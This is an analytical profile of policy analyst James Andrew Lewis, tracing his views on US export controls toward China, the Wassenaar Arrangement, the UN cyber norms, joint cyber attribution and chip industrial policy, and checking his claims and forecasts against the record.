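# James Andrew Lewis on export controls and US–China technology competition

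## Who is James Andrew Lewis, and what did he negotiate?

James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat and Commerce Department official, writes about technology and security policy. For years he ran the technology program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Much of his work concerns export controls, especially their use against China. These rules forbid selling or transferring an item abroad without a government license. He has written almost as much about how states behave in cyberspace. He helped draft an international agreement in each field and later judged both agreements too weak.

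### Career and funding

Lewis served at the Departments of State and Commerce, as a Foreign Service officer and then in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career civil service. Early in his career, he advised the US military commands that ran the 1989 invasion of Panama and the 1990 buildup in the Persian Gulf. At Commerce, according to the Vail Symposium's *James Andrew Lewis*, he led the department's work on national security and espionage concerns in high-technology trade with China. *James Lewis*, a profile from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), adds that he wrote policies that loosened controls on exporting encryption and reconnaissance satellites, and that he directed the first substantial rewrite of US arms export rules.

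Lewis was a senior vice president at CSIS and directed its Strategic Technologies Program, and he still held both posts in 2023. By September 2025 he had become a non-resident senior adviser there. Matt Pearl was directing the program by March 2026, according to the agenda for CSIS's *U.S.–ROK Cyber Cooperation* event. Lewis is also a distinguished fellow at CEPA. For years he has led an unofficial dialogue on cybersecurity with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank.

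Several of his sponsors have a stake in the policies he writes about. The Japan External Trade Organization, a Japanese government body that promotes trade and investment, supported his 2023 white paper, *Rethinking Technology Transfer Policy toward China*. It also supported the series that included his 2019 report on chips, as did the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US Chamber of Commerce, Microsoft and others. Chipmakers generally gain from lighter controls, so the industry's support is relevant to Lewis's argument that controls on chips hurt American firms, though it doesn't show that the money shaped the argument. South Korea's National Security Research Institute paid for his recent reports on Korean cyber defense. He also sits on the board of a communications company, which is not named in his CEPA profile.

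### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US Commerce Department authority over exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military uses). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules.

The basic instrument is a control list, which describes items by their technical characteristics. It often sets a threshold, such as listing only processors above a certain performance. An exporter checks the item against the list and then the destination. If that combination requires a license, the exporter applies to BIS, which can grant the license, refuse it or attach conditions.

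A threshold doesn't depend on who the buyer is, so BIS also keeps lists of end users. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organizations that need a license for many goods that others can buy without one. BIS added 143 names to it in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to the figures in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

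A catch-all control goes further by restricting items based on who will use them and for what, whatever their specifications. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, Wolf supported such controls for mass surveillance because most of the equipment involved is ordinary commercial goods, and a list that covered it would also restrict a great deal of harmless trade. The drawback is that exporters have to know their customers, who will lie if they have something to hide.

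Current rules mix these methods. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect in November, controls advanced chips, but the license requirement depends on who the customer's customers are. It covers overseas data centers that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned companies there that meet reporting requirements.

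### The Wassenaar Arrangement

One country's export controls achieve little if the buyer can get the same thing from another country, so during the Cold War Western governments coordinated their restrictions through CoCom, a committee they formed in 1949 to limit military-related transfers to communist states. Governments declared its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, at The Hague in December 1995 and, according to Grimmett's report for Congress, formally established it in July 1996.

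NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* counts 42 participating states. They agree on common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods, and each government applies the lists through its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Changes to the lists need consensus, so any member can block one, and both Russia and Ukraine are members. A Commerce official quoted in Inside U.S. Trade's *BIS considering ‘what comes next’ for multilateral export control regimes* said that the arrangement has no function for removing a member.

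Biographies of Lewis differ on how large a part he played in creating the arrangement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *James Lewis* says he helped organize it and led the first US delegation to its Experts Group, which dealt with advanced civilian and military technologies. CEPA goes further and says he co-drafted the text. Subjects usually supply these biographies themselves, so the co-drafting claim rests largely on his word, though nothing in the other accounts contradicts it.

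By the time of his 2023 white paper, Lewis was calling the Wassenaar Arrangement "hobbled." One reason was Russia's membership. Another was that governments had designed it for the end of the Cold War, when including Russia made sense, and its strategic purpose had since disappeared. His most important complaint was that it does nothing about the theft of intellectual property, because license requirements apply to sales and not to designs copied by hackers. He recommended that governments keep using Wassenaar but not rely on it.

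The record supports him on Russia. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025) explains that Wassenaar has produced fewer results in recent years because Russia can veto proposals. Members have started to bypass it. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes individual states adopting their own controls on critical technologies during 2024, and BIS introducing a framework that September for controls among smaller groups of countries. No export control regime could address the complaint about theft, however, so it is better read as an argument for having other tools as well.

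Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, shares the diagnosis but draws a more drastic conclusion. At a staff meeting in March 2025, he called the multilateral system "less effective and less relevant" and said the agency should move away from bodies like Wassenaar. He put the US technological lead over China at 18 to 36 months and did not intend to spend 12 of those months in structured dialogues. He planned to decide which controls the United States wanted from its allies and then "go and get it", with a second plan ready in case they refused. In Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums* (2025), two senior House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Zoe Lofgren, warned that bullied allies would hedge toward China.

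Kessler has not softened his position since. On March 30, 2026, Export Compliance Daily, citing unnamed sources, reported that the BIS chief wanted to limit both US participation in Wassenaar and the controls that come out of it. Lewis's CSIS page lists him among the experts cited in the article. In his July 2026 testimony to the House, Kessler emphasized enforcement, saying that BIS penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Lewis also thinks Wassenaar is outdated, but the remedy he proposed in 2023 depends on allies acting together over many years, and Kessler says there is no time for that kind of patient diplomacy.

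### The UN norms for cyberspace

Lewis's other negotiation took place at the United Nations, which convened a series of Groups of Governmental Experts to work out how states should behave in cyberspace. His involvement is also recorded outside his own biographies, in the UN reports of 2013 and 2015. Both thank the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, the groups' consultant, and name Lewis as one of its representatives. CEPA says he drafted these two reports and the 2010 one at the direction of the groups' chairs.

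The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013) established that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. Experts from 15 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed to it. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), experts from 20 countries went further and recommended eleven norms. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. They should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency response teams, and they should answer reasonable requests for help from a state under attack. Other norms cover human rights online, supply chain security and the reporting of software vulnerabilities.

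All eleven are voluntary and non-binding, and none mentions espionage. The ban on damaging infrastructure covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it adds little to existing law. The General Assembly endorsed the report by consensus and called on all member states to be guided by it, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *Joint OEWG Proposal Survey of National Implementation* (2020).

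Lewis's account of this history in the white paper is muddled and does not match the UN documents. He dates the norms to 2021 and says an Australian chaired the group that defined them. He also writes that China was the lone holdout until the day before a visit by Xi Jinping to the United States, when fear of embarrassment led it to accept limits on its commercial espionage. According to the UN documents, the group that wrote the norms finished in June 2015 under a Brazilian chair, Carlos Perez, and had no Australian member. The later group, which reported in 2021, also had a Brazilian chair, as UNODA's *Group of Governmental Experts* records.

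Deborah Stokes, the Australian chair, led the 2013 group. Its last session ran from June 3 to 7, and Xi met Barack Obama in California on June 7. So the story of the lone holdout very probably belongs to 2013, when the aim was to get China to agree that international law applies. Xi and Obama agreed separately on the commercial espionage promise in September 2015. Lewis seems to have run three events together. This looks like a slip of memory or editing, since his later reports date the norms correctly, but it matters because the white paper uses the episode as a precedent for pressing China on trade. The pressure in 2013 got China to accept a general principle in a non-binding text. The 2015 promise would have required China to give something up, and by Lewis's own account it lasted only a few months.

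### Attribution and active defense

Lewis says that the norms lack accountability, meaning that states agree to them but don't always obey them. A state that breaks them faces no penalty, so it has no reason to stop. The Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026) also finds that states' malicious activity continues despite the norms. Since 2025 Lewis has been working on what a penalty might look like, mostly with South Korea in mind.

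In *Mutual Defense in Cyberspace* (2025), Lewis and Julia Brock, a former colleague at CSIS, propose that the United States and South Korea, as a first step, attribute cyberattacks jointly, perhaps with Japan, Australia and others. They argue that governments have wrongly adopted the standard of proof used in court, where a guilty person must be identified beyond reasonable doubt. To decide how to respond, a government needs to know only which state is responsible, much as it need not name the pilot of an aircraft that crosses its border. The evidence can include technical traces, earlier incidents, reports from allies and whose interests the attack served.

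Brock and Lewis acknowledge the obstacles. The two countries classify intelligence differently, and South Korea's trade with China may make it reluctant to accuse Beijing in public. Joint attribution is also still rare. *Re-ordering Accountability*, a study of a European database of cyber incidents, found twenty public cases between 2015 and 2025. Naming the culprit may also do little by itself, and another CSIS paper, *South Korea’s Integrated Cyber Defense Framework*, warns that attribution without consequences can signal tolerance. Brock and Lewis likewise want attribution tied to sanctions, indictments and other penalties.

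*Active Cyber Defense in the Korean Context* (2026), which Lewis wrote alone, discusses those penalties. Active cyber defense means acting against attackers instead of relying on keeping them out. He thinks deterrence has failed because nobody has made a credible threat and because North Korea, already under heavy sanctions, is not deterred by more. He distinguishes two kinds of response in international law. Retorsion is unfriendly but lawful, like expelling diplomats. A countermeasure, such as hacking another state's network, would normally be illegal and is allowed only as a temporary, proportionate response to a prior wrongful act. Lewis expects countermeasures to work better against North Korea. He would first target its money by seizing stolen cryptocurrency and breaking up laundering networks, then disable the servers that control its attacks. Some of these operations would be preemptive.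 He expects them to make the hacking less profitable and less harmful, but not to stop it.

The weak point in Lewis's argument is escalation. He calls the risk overstated because no cyberattack in some thirty years has led to a wider conflict, and he would keep responses below the level of a use of force. But for most of those years the victims held back, as he complains, so the record is little evidence of what happens once they retaliate. He also concedes that retaliating against North Korea, a nuclear-armed state, is riskier than retaliating in any other cyber conflict.

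Proportionality is another difficulty. Lewis wants governments to weigh a response against the cumulative effect of a campaign of attacks, which leaves them considerable room for judgment. In war games described in CSIS's *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, players facing a massive attack on the United States wanted a proportional response, "as soon as we figure out what a proportional response is." As a partial answer, *Building a Robust U.S.-ROK Cyber Alliance*, a May 2026 report by Bae, Brock and colleagues including Lewis, proposed a common scale for rating the severity of attacks, so that the United States and South Korea could at least start from the same assessment.

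## Which technologies did Lewis want to keep from China, and did his answer change?

Since 2019 Lewis has wanted to guard the means of making advanced technology more closely than the products. For chips, this means keeping chipmaking equipment from China and worrying less about the chips themselves, though his position on selling chips has changed. In 2019 he saw little risk in selling them to commercial buyers. In 2021 he wanted to withhold the more advanced ones, and by 2023 he wanted to allow their sale again because he thought the restrictions had backfired.

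### 2019: protect the know-how, sell the product

The 2018 export control law told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed protection, and the department asked the public how to do it. Lewis's reply appeared in 2019 as CSIS's *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. He thought officials were still asking Cold War questions, such as how close the Soviet Union was to the state of the art. He wanted them to ask whether the United States was willing to let China have a technology, and whether trying to stop the transfer would do more harm than good to American innovation.

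Lewis advised BIS to restrict intellectual property, know-how and production equipment, and generally to leave finished goods alone. A Chinese company that takes a product apart still has to work out how to make it, and he thought such reverse engineering would succeed in only a few fields, including biotechnology and advanced surveillance. His main example was Kuka, a German robotics firm that a Chinese company had bought. The purchase gave China technology it had been unable to get before, and Lewis wanted close review of any such deal. But he would generally have let legitimate Chinese manufacturers buy the robots.

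He applied the same reasoning to graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that now trains and runs most AI models. Some people wanted to stop GPU sales to Chinese smart-car companies. Lewis accepted that GPUs might count as a foundational technology, but saw no unacceptable risk in selling them to commercial users.

For technologies too immature for a precise threshold, he proposed a catch-all control aimed at users connected to the Chinese military and security services. He conceded that such a control might cover too much, so he wanted to start narrowly. Fundamental research would stay free of controls, as it had under a 1985 Reagan administration directive. He considered much of the AI and quantum research of the time close to fundamental research, partly because many AI algorithms were already public.

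The catch-all depends on distinguishing civilian buyers from military ones, a difficulty Lewis set aside in a parenthesis. Layton (2020) argued in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* that no clear line separates the two, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" obliges companies and universities to cooperate with the armed forces. Lewis moved partway toward this view in his 2023 CSIS white paper, where he wrote that the policy complicates any effort to manage technology transfer.

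His other major text of early 2019, CSIS's *China’s Pursuit of Semiconductor Independence*, explains why he wasn't more alarmed. Only 16 percent of the chips used in China were made there, and only half of those by Chinese firms. The government wanted to produce 40 percent by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. To meet the first target, China had to multiply its share two and a half times in about two years. Lewis advised readers not to take Chinese plans too seriously and to look at spending instead. China planned to invest $118 billion over five years, about $24 billion a year, while Intel alone was investing over $13 billion a year in research and development.

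China had spent billions on chips in earlier decades with little success. Lewis thought its firms were held back mainly by a lack of experience and know-how, not by a lack of access to equipment. If so, denying China machines should achieve less than he later claimed.

That September, in *Emerging Technologies and Managing the Risk of Tech Transfer to China*, Lewis (2019) called for new restrictions but wanted them to be incremental and flexible, because he thought openness makes the United States stronger.

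### 2021: a harder line

Policy tightened in September 2020, when, according to Layton, BIS designated the Chinese chipmaker SMIC a military end user, so that American firms needed a license to supply it. Lewis's own view had hardened by 2021. In a submission to the Commerce Department that year, published by CSIS as *Risks in the Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging Supply Chain*, he wrote that the general direction of policy should be toward more export restrictions.

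The submission, which refers readers to a May 2020 CSIS report on chip exports, sorts chips by how advanced they are. Lewis saw little risk in continuing to sell commodity chips, which are mass-produced and available from many suppliers. For Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, he proposed that the United States allow chips for 3G and older equipment but deny chips for 5G. He argued that denying 5G chips would hamper China's ability to build a global system for collecting signals intelligence and disprove Chinese companies' claim that they alone could make 5G. He would have allowed 4G chips only in exchange for something, such as an agreement on a broader China policy with Germany, which was still installing 4G.

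Equipment was a harder case for Lewis. He called it a logical choke point, meaning a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. By his rough count, American companies had half the market and Japanese companies a quarter. But China was also the largest customer, and the toolmakers said they needed revenue from sales there to fund research. He settled on blocking the most advanced machines and allowing limited sales of older ones, with subsidies to make up for lost revenue.

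Lewis's reasoning had changed along with his advice. In 2019 he had written that "economic security" should not justify controls, and that the United States had not previously restricted technology to keep a commercial advantage. He had also warned that splitting the two economies would be costly and against American interests. In 2021 he asked whether the United States should let its companies help China build a competing industry, and answered mostly no, because China meant to displace those companies anyway. He also called further decoupling inevitable and chips a good place to start. The 2023 white paper, by contrast, called decoupling unachievable.

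### October 2022 and the reversal on chips

The semiconductor export controls that the Biden administration issued on October 7, 2022, went well beyond what Lewis had proposed. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* traces the change in policy to a speech three weeks earlier by Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor. US policy had been to let rivals advance as long as they stayed a few generations behind. Sullivan said the United States must now keep as large a lead as possible.

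The new rules stopped the sale of many chips for Chinese supercomputers and covered certain chips made anywhere in the world with US equipment. They also restricted the supply of American tools to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. In *U.S. aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules*, a Reuters report, Nellis, Freifeld and Alper (2022) quoted Lewis as saying, "This will set the Chinese back years." He added that China would not give up on chipmaking. He compared the policies to the tough regulations at the height of the Cold War, but didn't say in the quoted remarks whether he meant that as praise.

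The following year, in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, Lewis concluded that the United States should export chips to China but not the technology to produce them. He still credited the equipment controls, which Japan and the Netherlands had by then joined, with setting China back years. But he now argued that the chip restrictions had only accelerated China's efforts to build its own industry. Huawei had announced that it would use Chinese-made 5G chips in its phones, and Lewis wrote that these were not as good as American chips but were good enough.

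| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity chip | | Sell | Sell |
| 5G chip | | Deny | Sell |
| GPU | Sell to commercial users | | Sell |
| Advanced chipmaking equipment | Restrict | Block, with limited sales of older models | Block |

The 2019 entry for equipment is based on his general rule about production equipment. The 2023 entries for chips are based on general advice, in which he made no exception for 5G or AI. He did keep one limit on buyers, since the white paper calls unrestricted transfers to the Chinese military foolhardy.

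Lewis's view of equipment barely changed, but he reversed his position on 5G chips within about two years, partly because he changed what he meant by a commodity. In 2021 he used the term for less advanced chips, and he asked the Commerce Department to separate them from the chips it should deny. In 2023 he wrote of "commodities goods like chips", as if all chips qualified. His argument that chips are too numerous to control, because manufacturers make billions of them, works well for ordinary processors but much less well for the most advanced GPUs, which few companies can make.

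### Do his historical cases apply to chips?

Lewis supported the reversal with four episodes in which, by his account, American controls hurt American industry.

In the 1980s a Japanese firm sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it build quieter submarines. The United States responded with tight controls on its own toolmakers, and most of them went out of business. Lewis gives no figures separating the effect of the controls from that of Japanese competition, which was already severe. The case also fits his conclusion poorly, because machine tools are production equipment, the category he wants to keep blocking. If controls on production equipment ruined one American industry, he needs to explain why they wouldn't ruin another.

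Lewis partly answers this in his 2021 submission, where he says that advanced chipmaking equipment has few alternative suppliers. Layton put the combined share of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands at 90 percent. A buyer refused by all three has almost no other supplier, whereas the Soviet Union had already found a Japanese seller. The case for blocking equipment therefore depends heavily on the allies, and US officials admitted in October 2022 that they had no promises from them.

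Satellites are a closer match. In the 1980s, Lewis writes, the United States allowed China to launch American satellites, and China learned from this how to improve its launch capabilities. The United States then blocked exports of satellites and their components and imposed burdensome license conditions on European satellite makers that used American parts. European companies developed their own components, and American suppliers permanently lost market share. East Asia Forum's *US chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023) cites the same precedent for what the industry calls "designing out" American parts. No country seemed able to make chips or equipment entirely without US technology in the short run, but in this industry the short run lasts only a few years. The lesson again applies to equipment as much as to chips, since foreign toolmakers can also replace American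 components. Lewis also claims that China now launches more satellites than the United States, but this was wrong when he wrote it, because SpaceX alone was launching far more than China.

Encryption is the weakest comparison with advanced chips. Until 1999 the United States forbade the export of strong encryption software, and foreign companies began to displace American ones. Lewis worked on loosening those controls. A competent team anywhere could write encryption software from published mathematics, whereas an advanced chip requires a factory full of machines that only a few companies can build.

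His last case does concern chips. In the early 2000s the United States tried to limit China's access to high-performance processors, and Commerce officials talked of keeping China two generations behind. Buyers could often use older chips instead, and Lewis says the attempt inspired China to try harder to build its own industry. Perhaps it did, but his own 2019 report describes decades of Chinese investment with poor results. Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* finds that Chinese chipmakers improved over those decades but failed to catch up because their foreign competitors improved faster.

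The white paper adds the example of drones, where US restrictions encouraged other countries, such as Turkey, to build their own industries. In most of these cases, the replacement came from a third country, not from the target of the controls. The cases are therefore good evidence against controls that the United States imposes alone, but weaker evidence about whether China can replace a chip that all the main producers refuse to sell it.

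### Did the controls speed China up?

In 2021 Lewis wrote that the US decision on chip sales was "irrelevant" to China's effort to build its own industry, and that continued sales would not discourage it. In 2023 he wrote that restricting sales had led China to accelerate the effort through subsidies and espionage. These claims conflict, because if China was going to spend the money whatever the US did, the restrictions can't have made it spend much more. Lewis does not acknowledge the change. The white paper contains both the claim that China will progress "irrespective of Western constraints" and the claim that controls give opponents an incentive.

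The dates support the 2021 version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), China issued its national chip policy in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, repeated the aim of leading the world in chips by 2030. In 2016 Xi Jinping called foreign control of core technology China's greatest hidden danger. All of this came before the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE in 2018, restricted Huawei in 2019 and imposed the October 2022 controls. State money was already decisive, too. ITIF's *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021) found that Chinese companies had 9 percent of the world market for logic chips in 2019 and probably would not have had even that without massive government intervention.

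US controls may still have sped up China's push for self-sufficiency. A CSIS paper on Huawei's smartphones also says self-sufficiency was already a top policy, but calls the ZTE and Huawei controls a landmark for Chinese national security officials. East Asia Forum likewise says China's efforts were already underway and expects the 2022 rules to speed them up.

The best argument for Lewis's later claim concerns companies more than the state. He could have made it in 2019, when he observed that Chinese companies preferred to design chips and have specialists like Taiwan's TSMC manufacture them, while the government wanted factories at home. In 2023 he wrote that Chinese manufacturers would still rather buy American chips. Controls remove that choice, giving companies that had little interest in self-sufficiency a reason to pursue it. CSIS (2024) describes this happening, with both the government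 and companies working to replace American technology throughout the supply chain. Steinfeld (2025) also warns that controls give Chinese firms, as well as their government, more reason to invest at home.

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes how critics think export controls on AI chips help Chinese chip designers. The Chinese designers could not match the American companies Nvidia and AMD on performance, so they could not win the customers they needed to gain scale and catch up. In the critics' view, the controls gave them a market by shutting out Nvidia and AMD.

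But customers are of limited use to a designer who can't get the chips made. The United States had earlier required a license to sell Huawei any chip made with US technology, wherever the factory was. The Carnegie Endowment judges that this hurt Huawei badly, but that the rules mattered only as long as China could not make its own cutting-edge chips. The strength of the critics' argument therefore depends on how well the equipment controls work. If they work, Chinese designers gain buyers they can't fully supply, and the restrictions on chips hurt China more than they help it. If China still gets the equipment, Lewis is more likely to be right about chips, but the equipment controls, which are half of his own policy, will have failed.

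CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that the restrictions have limited China's access to the equipment it needs for next-generation production, while China has stepped up its investment and American firms have lost market share. These findings support the view that the controls added urgency and customers to an existing Chinese program, which is a more modest claim than the one Lewis made in 2023. Lewis gives no figures for Chinese spending or output before and after the controls, so it is unclear from his account how much they added.

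### His forecasts against the record

In 2019 Lewis expected China to keep importing chips for many years and thought that a purely national industry would remain second-best. In 2021 he wrote that China could not make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. He predicted that it would eventually succeed in building its own industry, but that this would probably take a decade.

ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) put China about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. China also trailed in memory chips and equipment, though its companies had made inroads in chip design and older types of chip. These findings fit the 2019 forecast fairly well. They fit Lewis's statement about equipment less well, because China was making some equipment, even though it trailed.

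Lewis did not define what counts as having an industry, and whether his ten-year forecast holds depends on the definition. If it means making 5G phone chips good enough to get around the controls, China needed about two years by his own account. If it means matching the leading manufacturers, a five-year gap in 2024 makes his date of about 2031 look reasonable, and possibly too early.

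## What did Lewis want besides export controls?

Lewis has long argued that export controls are not enough on their own. In his 2023 CSIS white paper, he wrote that they will fall short unless they are part of a wider diplomatic program that sets out what China must change and penalizes it until it does. He also thought China was more dangerous as a supplier than as a customer, so most of his other proposals deal with what China sells and what the West can make for itself. He did want export controls on chipmaking equipment, but he wanted Japan and Europe to impose them too.

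### Equipment controls with Japan and the Netherlands

In March 2020, Lewis asked Congress to require a new control regime for chipmaking equipment, with deadlines, developed with Japanese and European partners. His written statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *5G Supply Chain Security* (2020).

Lewis estimated that American companies had only half the equipment market, so a ban by the United States alone would leave Japanese companies, the Dutch company ASML and others free to supply China. He warned in his 2021 CSIS submission that if Washington cut China off completely, other countries would be strongly tempted to step in with their own producers. He wanted the pace of new restrictions to depend on allied agreement, and he expected Japan to go along and Europe to hesitate.

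The Dutch have more influence over chip production than their market share suggests, because a chip factory needs many kinds of machine and lacking one can stop production. According to CSIS, the Dutch company ASML has a virtual monopoly on the most critical machines. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes the controls that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to by late 2023. The Netherlands blocked exports of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Japan required licenses for 23 types of technology, including tools that only Japanese companies make. The two countries' rules didn't name China. Unlike American controls, they also didn't cover goods made abroad, so companies could keep selling to China through overseas subsidiaries.

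It was early for Lewis to conclude in his 2023 CSIS commentary that these controls had set China back years. The allied controls had not fully taken effect, and Chinese chipmakers were using the delay to stockpile Dutch and Japanese machines. CSIS called the idea that the allies could significantly slow China "a hypothesis—nothing more". Its evidence was mixed. China's leading toolmaker was about to deliver its first machine for 28-nanometer chips, several generations behind the 2- and 3-nanometer frontier. But SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, expected a delay of only one or two quarters at a new plant because of trouble getting equipment.

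SMIC was also widely reported to have made the 7-nanometer chip in Huawei's 2023 phone, using older ASML machines and American tools. Lewis cited Huawei's chips as proof that restricting chip sales had backfired. But they are at least as much evidence that the equipment controls he was praising had gaps.

The controls seem to have held best where the Dutch monopoly is strongest. Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026) quotes Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the October 2022 rules, as saying in January 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were still "a couple of generations" behind because they lacked tools. Estevez was judging his own policy, but Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* also puts Taiwan's TSMC far ahead. It adds that Beijing is funding several ways to work around the missing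 machines, including its own EUV prototypes.

American legislators still see gaps in the allied rules. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, especially equipment from allied countries. *True security and competitiveness come from openness and cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, called the restrictions self-defeating. Washington also makes its own exceptions. It has licensed TSMC to keep shipping American equipment to the company's factories in China, according to CEPA's *US Chips and China*.

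The main objection to equipment controls is that American toolmakers lose their largest market. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that current US technology controls both let key technology leak to China and give American firms less reason to invest. Lewis foresaw the investment problem in 2021 and proposed public funding to address it.

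### Subsidies and a shared supply chain

Lewis wrote in 2021 that if losing the Chinese market damaged the toolmakers' research budgets, federal programs "must compensate" through subsidies, workforce programs and joint research with allies. A year later, in CSIS's *Strengthening a Transnational Semiconductor Industry*, he conceded that governments were not prepared to compensate companies for lost sales to China. He did not say what should happen to the toolmakers instead.

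Lewis had more success with his case for subsidizing chip factories. In CSIS's *Semiconductors and Security*, written while Congress was debating what became the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, he blamed the fall in the US share of world chip fabrication to 12 percent mainly on the lack of American subsidies. Other governments were offering money immediately. A factory takes three years to build, so companies would soon choose their sites, and he thought the United States would have to wait years for the next round of investment if it missed this one. To those who disliked giving money to rich companies, he replied that in World War II the government had built whole factories and later sold them to private owners, often at nominal prices.

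Lewis wanted Japan, the United States and the European Union to form the core of a chip supply chain in which each did what it was good at, rather than bring the entire industry to the United States. He argued that the problem was China, not foreign production, and found it hard to imagine Ireland, Costa Rica or Israel embargoing the United States. He did worry about Taiwan, because TSMC had half the world market for contract chipmaking and was within easy reach of Chinese forces, so he wanted Taiwanese companies to build plants elsewhere. He advised Europe to expand in older chips, testing and packaging before trying to build cutting-edge factories, which cost more than $12 billion each. He also thought Washington was overlooking cheap parts such as capacitors and transistors, which the United States needed from China to make digital goods, just as China needed American chips.

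Parts of this plan conflict. Lewis wrote that industrial policy requires governments to accept national champions. His model was the B-17 bomber, for which the US Army wrote a specification and held a competition that Boeing won. But he also wanted allies to share a supply chain, and he recalled that an earlier attempt to build a transatlantic defense industry ran into trouble because each side protected its own companies. He was also inconsistent about packaging and testing. In one 2022 text he wanted allies to take this work away from China, and in the other he defended American companies' right to invest in it there.

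That defense was part of his argument against attaching conditions to the subsidies. Some legislators wanted recipients to give up future investment in China, but Lewis thought this would only hurt American firms and leave the market to others. Congress included some conditions in the final law, which CSIS's *Sourcing Requirements and U.S. Technological Competitiveness* calls guardrails. They let the government take money back from companies that expand certain production in China or share sensitive technology. In 2023, Lewis nevertheless described the act as a valuable step.

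Most of the money did go to factories. Christopher Cytera wrote in a 2026 article for CEPA that the act had a budget of $59 billion and that two-thirds of it was for foundries, with Intel and TSMC building in Arizona, Samsung in Texas and Micron in New York. A new round of $874 million, announced in summer 2026, is closer to what Lewis recommended. It would support packaging, memory and optical connections, but the government has so far signed only letters of intent. Cytera also describes a project in which 12 American and Japanese firms develop packaging technology together.

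*Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?* (Scissors 2025) lists waste, corruption and distorted markets as the usual drawbacks of industrial policy, and a supply chain that is harder to disrupt as a benefit. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2022 that allies might end up in a subsidy race, each supporting only its own industry, and that the United States would probably have to keep paying to stay at the leading edge. Lewis, writing earlier that year, was less worried about such a race. He argued that it had been going on for years, since 10 of the 11 countries with major chip industries already used subsidies, and that growing demand would absorb any glut. Neither argument addresses the need for repeated funding, which is a problem for his position because he also thought that democracies would not match China's steady spending.

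### Trusted suppliers, from Huawei to software

Lewis testified about Huawei and 5G to the Senate Judiciary Committee on May 14, 2019, and to the Senate Commerce Committee on March 4, 2020. At the first hearing, he said that 5G would shape the digital economy and that the United States could manage the risk (Lewis 2019, *5G The Impact on National Security Intellectual Property and Competition*).

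His written answers after the first hearing, *Responses to Questions for the Record* (2019), explain why he distrusted Chinese equipment regardless of how its manufacturer behaved. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to help the security services, with no right of appeal. Telecom equipment stays connected to its manufacturer, so a product that is safe today could become a spying tool overnight if the government asked. Buyers therefore had to decide whether to trust the Chinese government. Lewis wrote that the espionage risk "cannot be mitigated effectively".

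By the time of the second hearing, Britain had adopted a partial ban, which barred Huawei from about two-thirds of its network and from areas around sensitive government sites. In his written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, Lewis still called a full ban the best outcome for security, but he wanted the United States to help allies make partial bans work. Germany was a particular concern because China had threatened to retaliate against its car exports, and he thought American threats to cut off intelligence sharing would not persuade it. Nokia, which competes with Huawei and would benefit from a full ban, was more critical of partial bans in its written statement, arguing that a breach in one part of a network could spread to the rest.

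Lewis expected other countries to follow the British example, but Britain abandoned it that July, when the government ordered Huawei out of 5G networks by the end of 2027. New US restrictions on Huawei's chip supply had led British security officials to doubt that they could still vouch for its equipment. These export controls probably did more to change British policy than the quiet diplomacy Lewis recommended.

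He also wanted to keep Huawei's competitors in business. He suggested that the Pentagon fund research at Nokia and Ericsson, and that governments favor suppliers from democracies even at a higher price. In the longer run he expected telecom networks to rely more on software and standard chips, where American and Japanese companies were strong.

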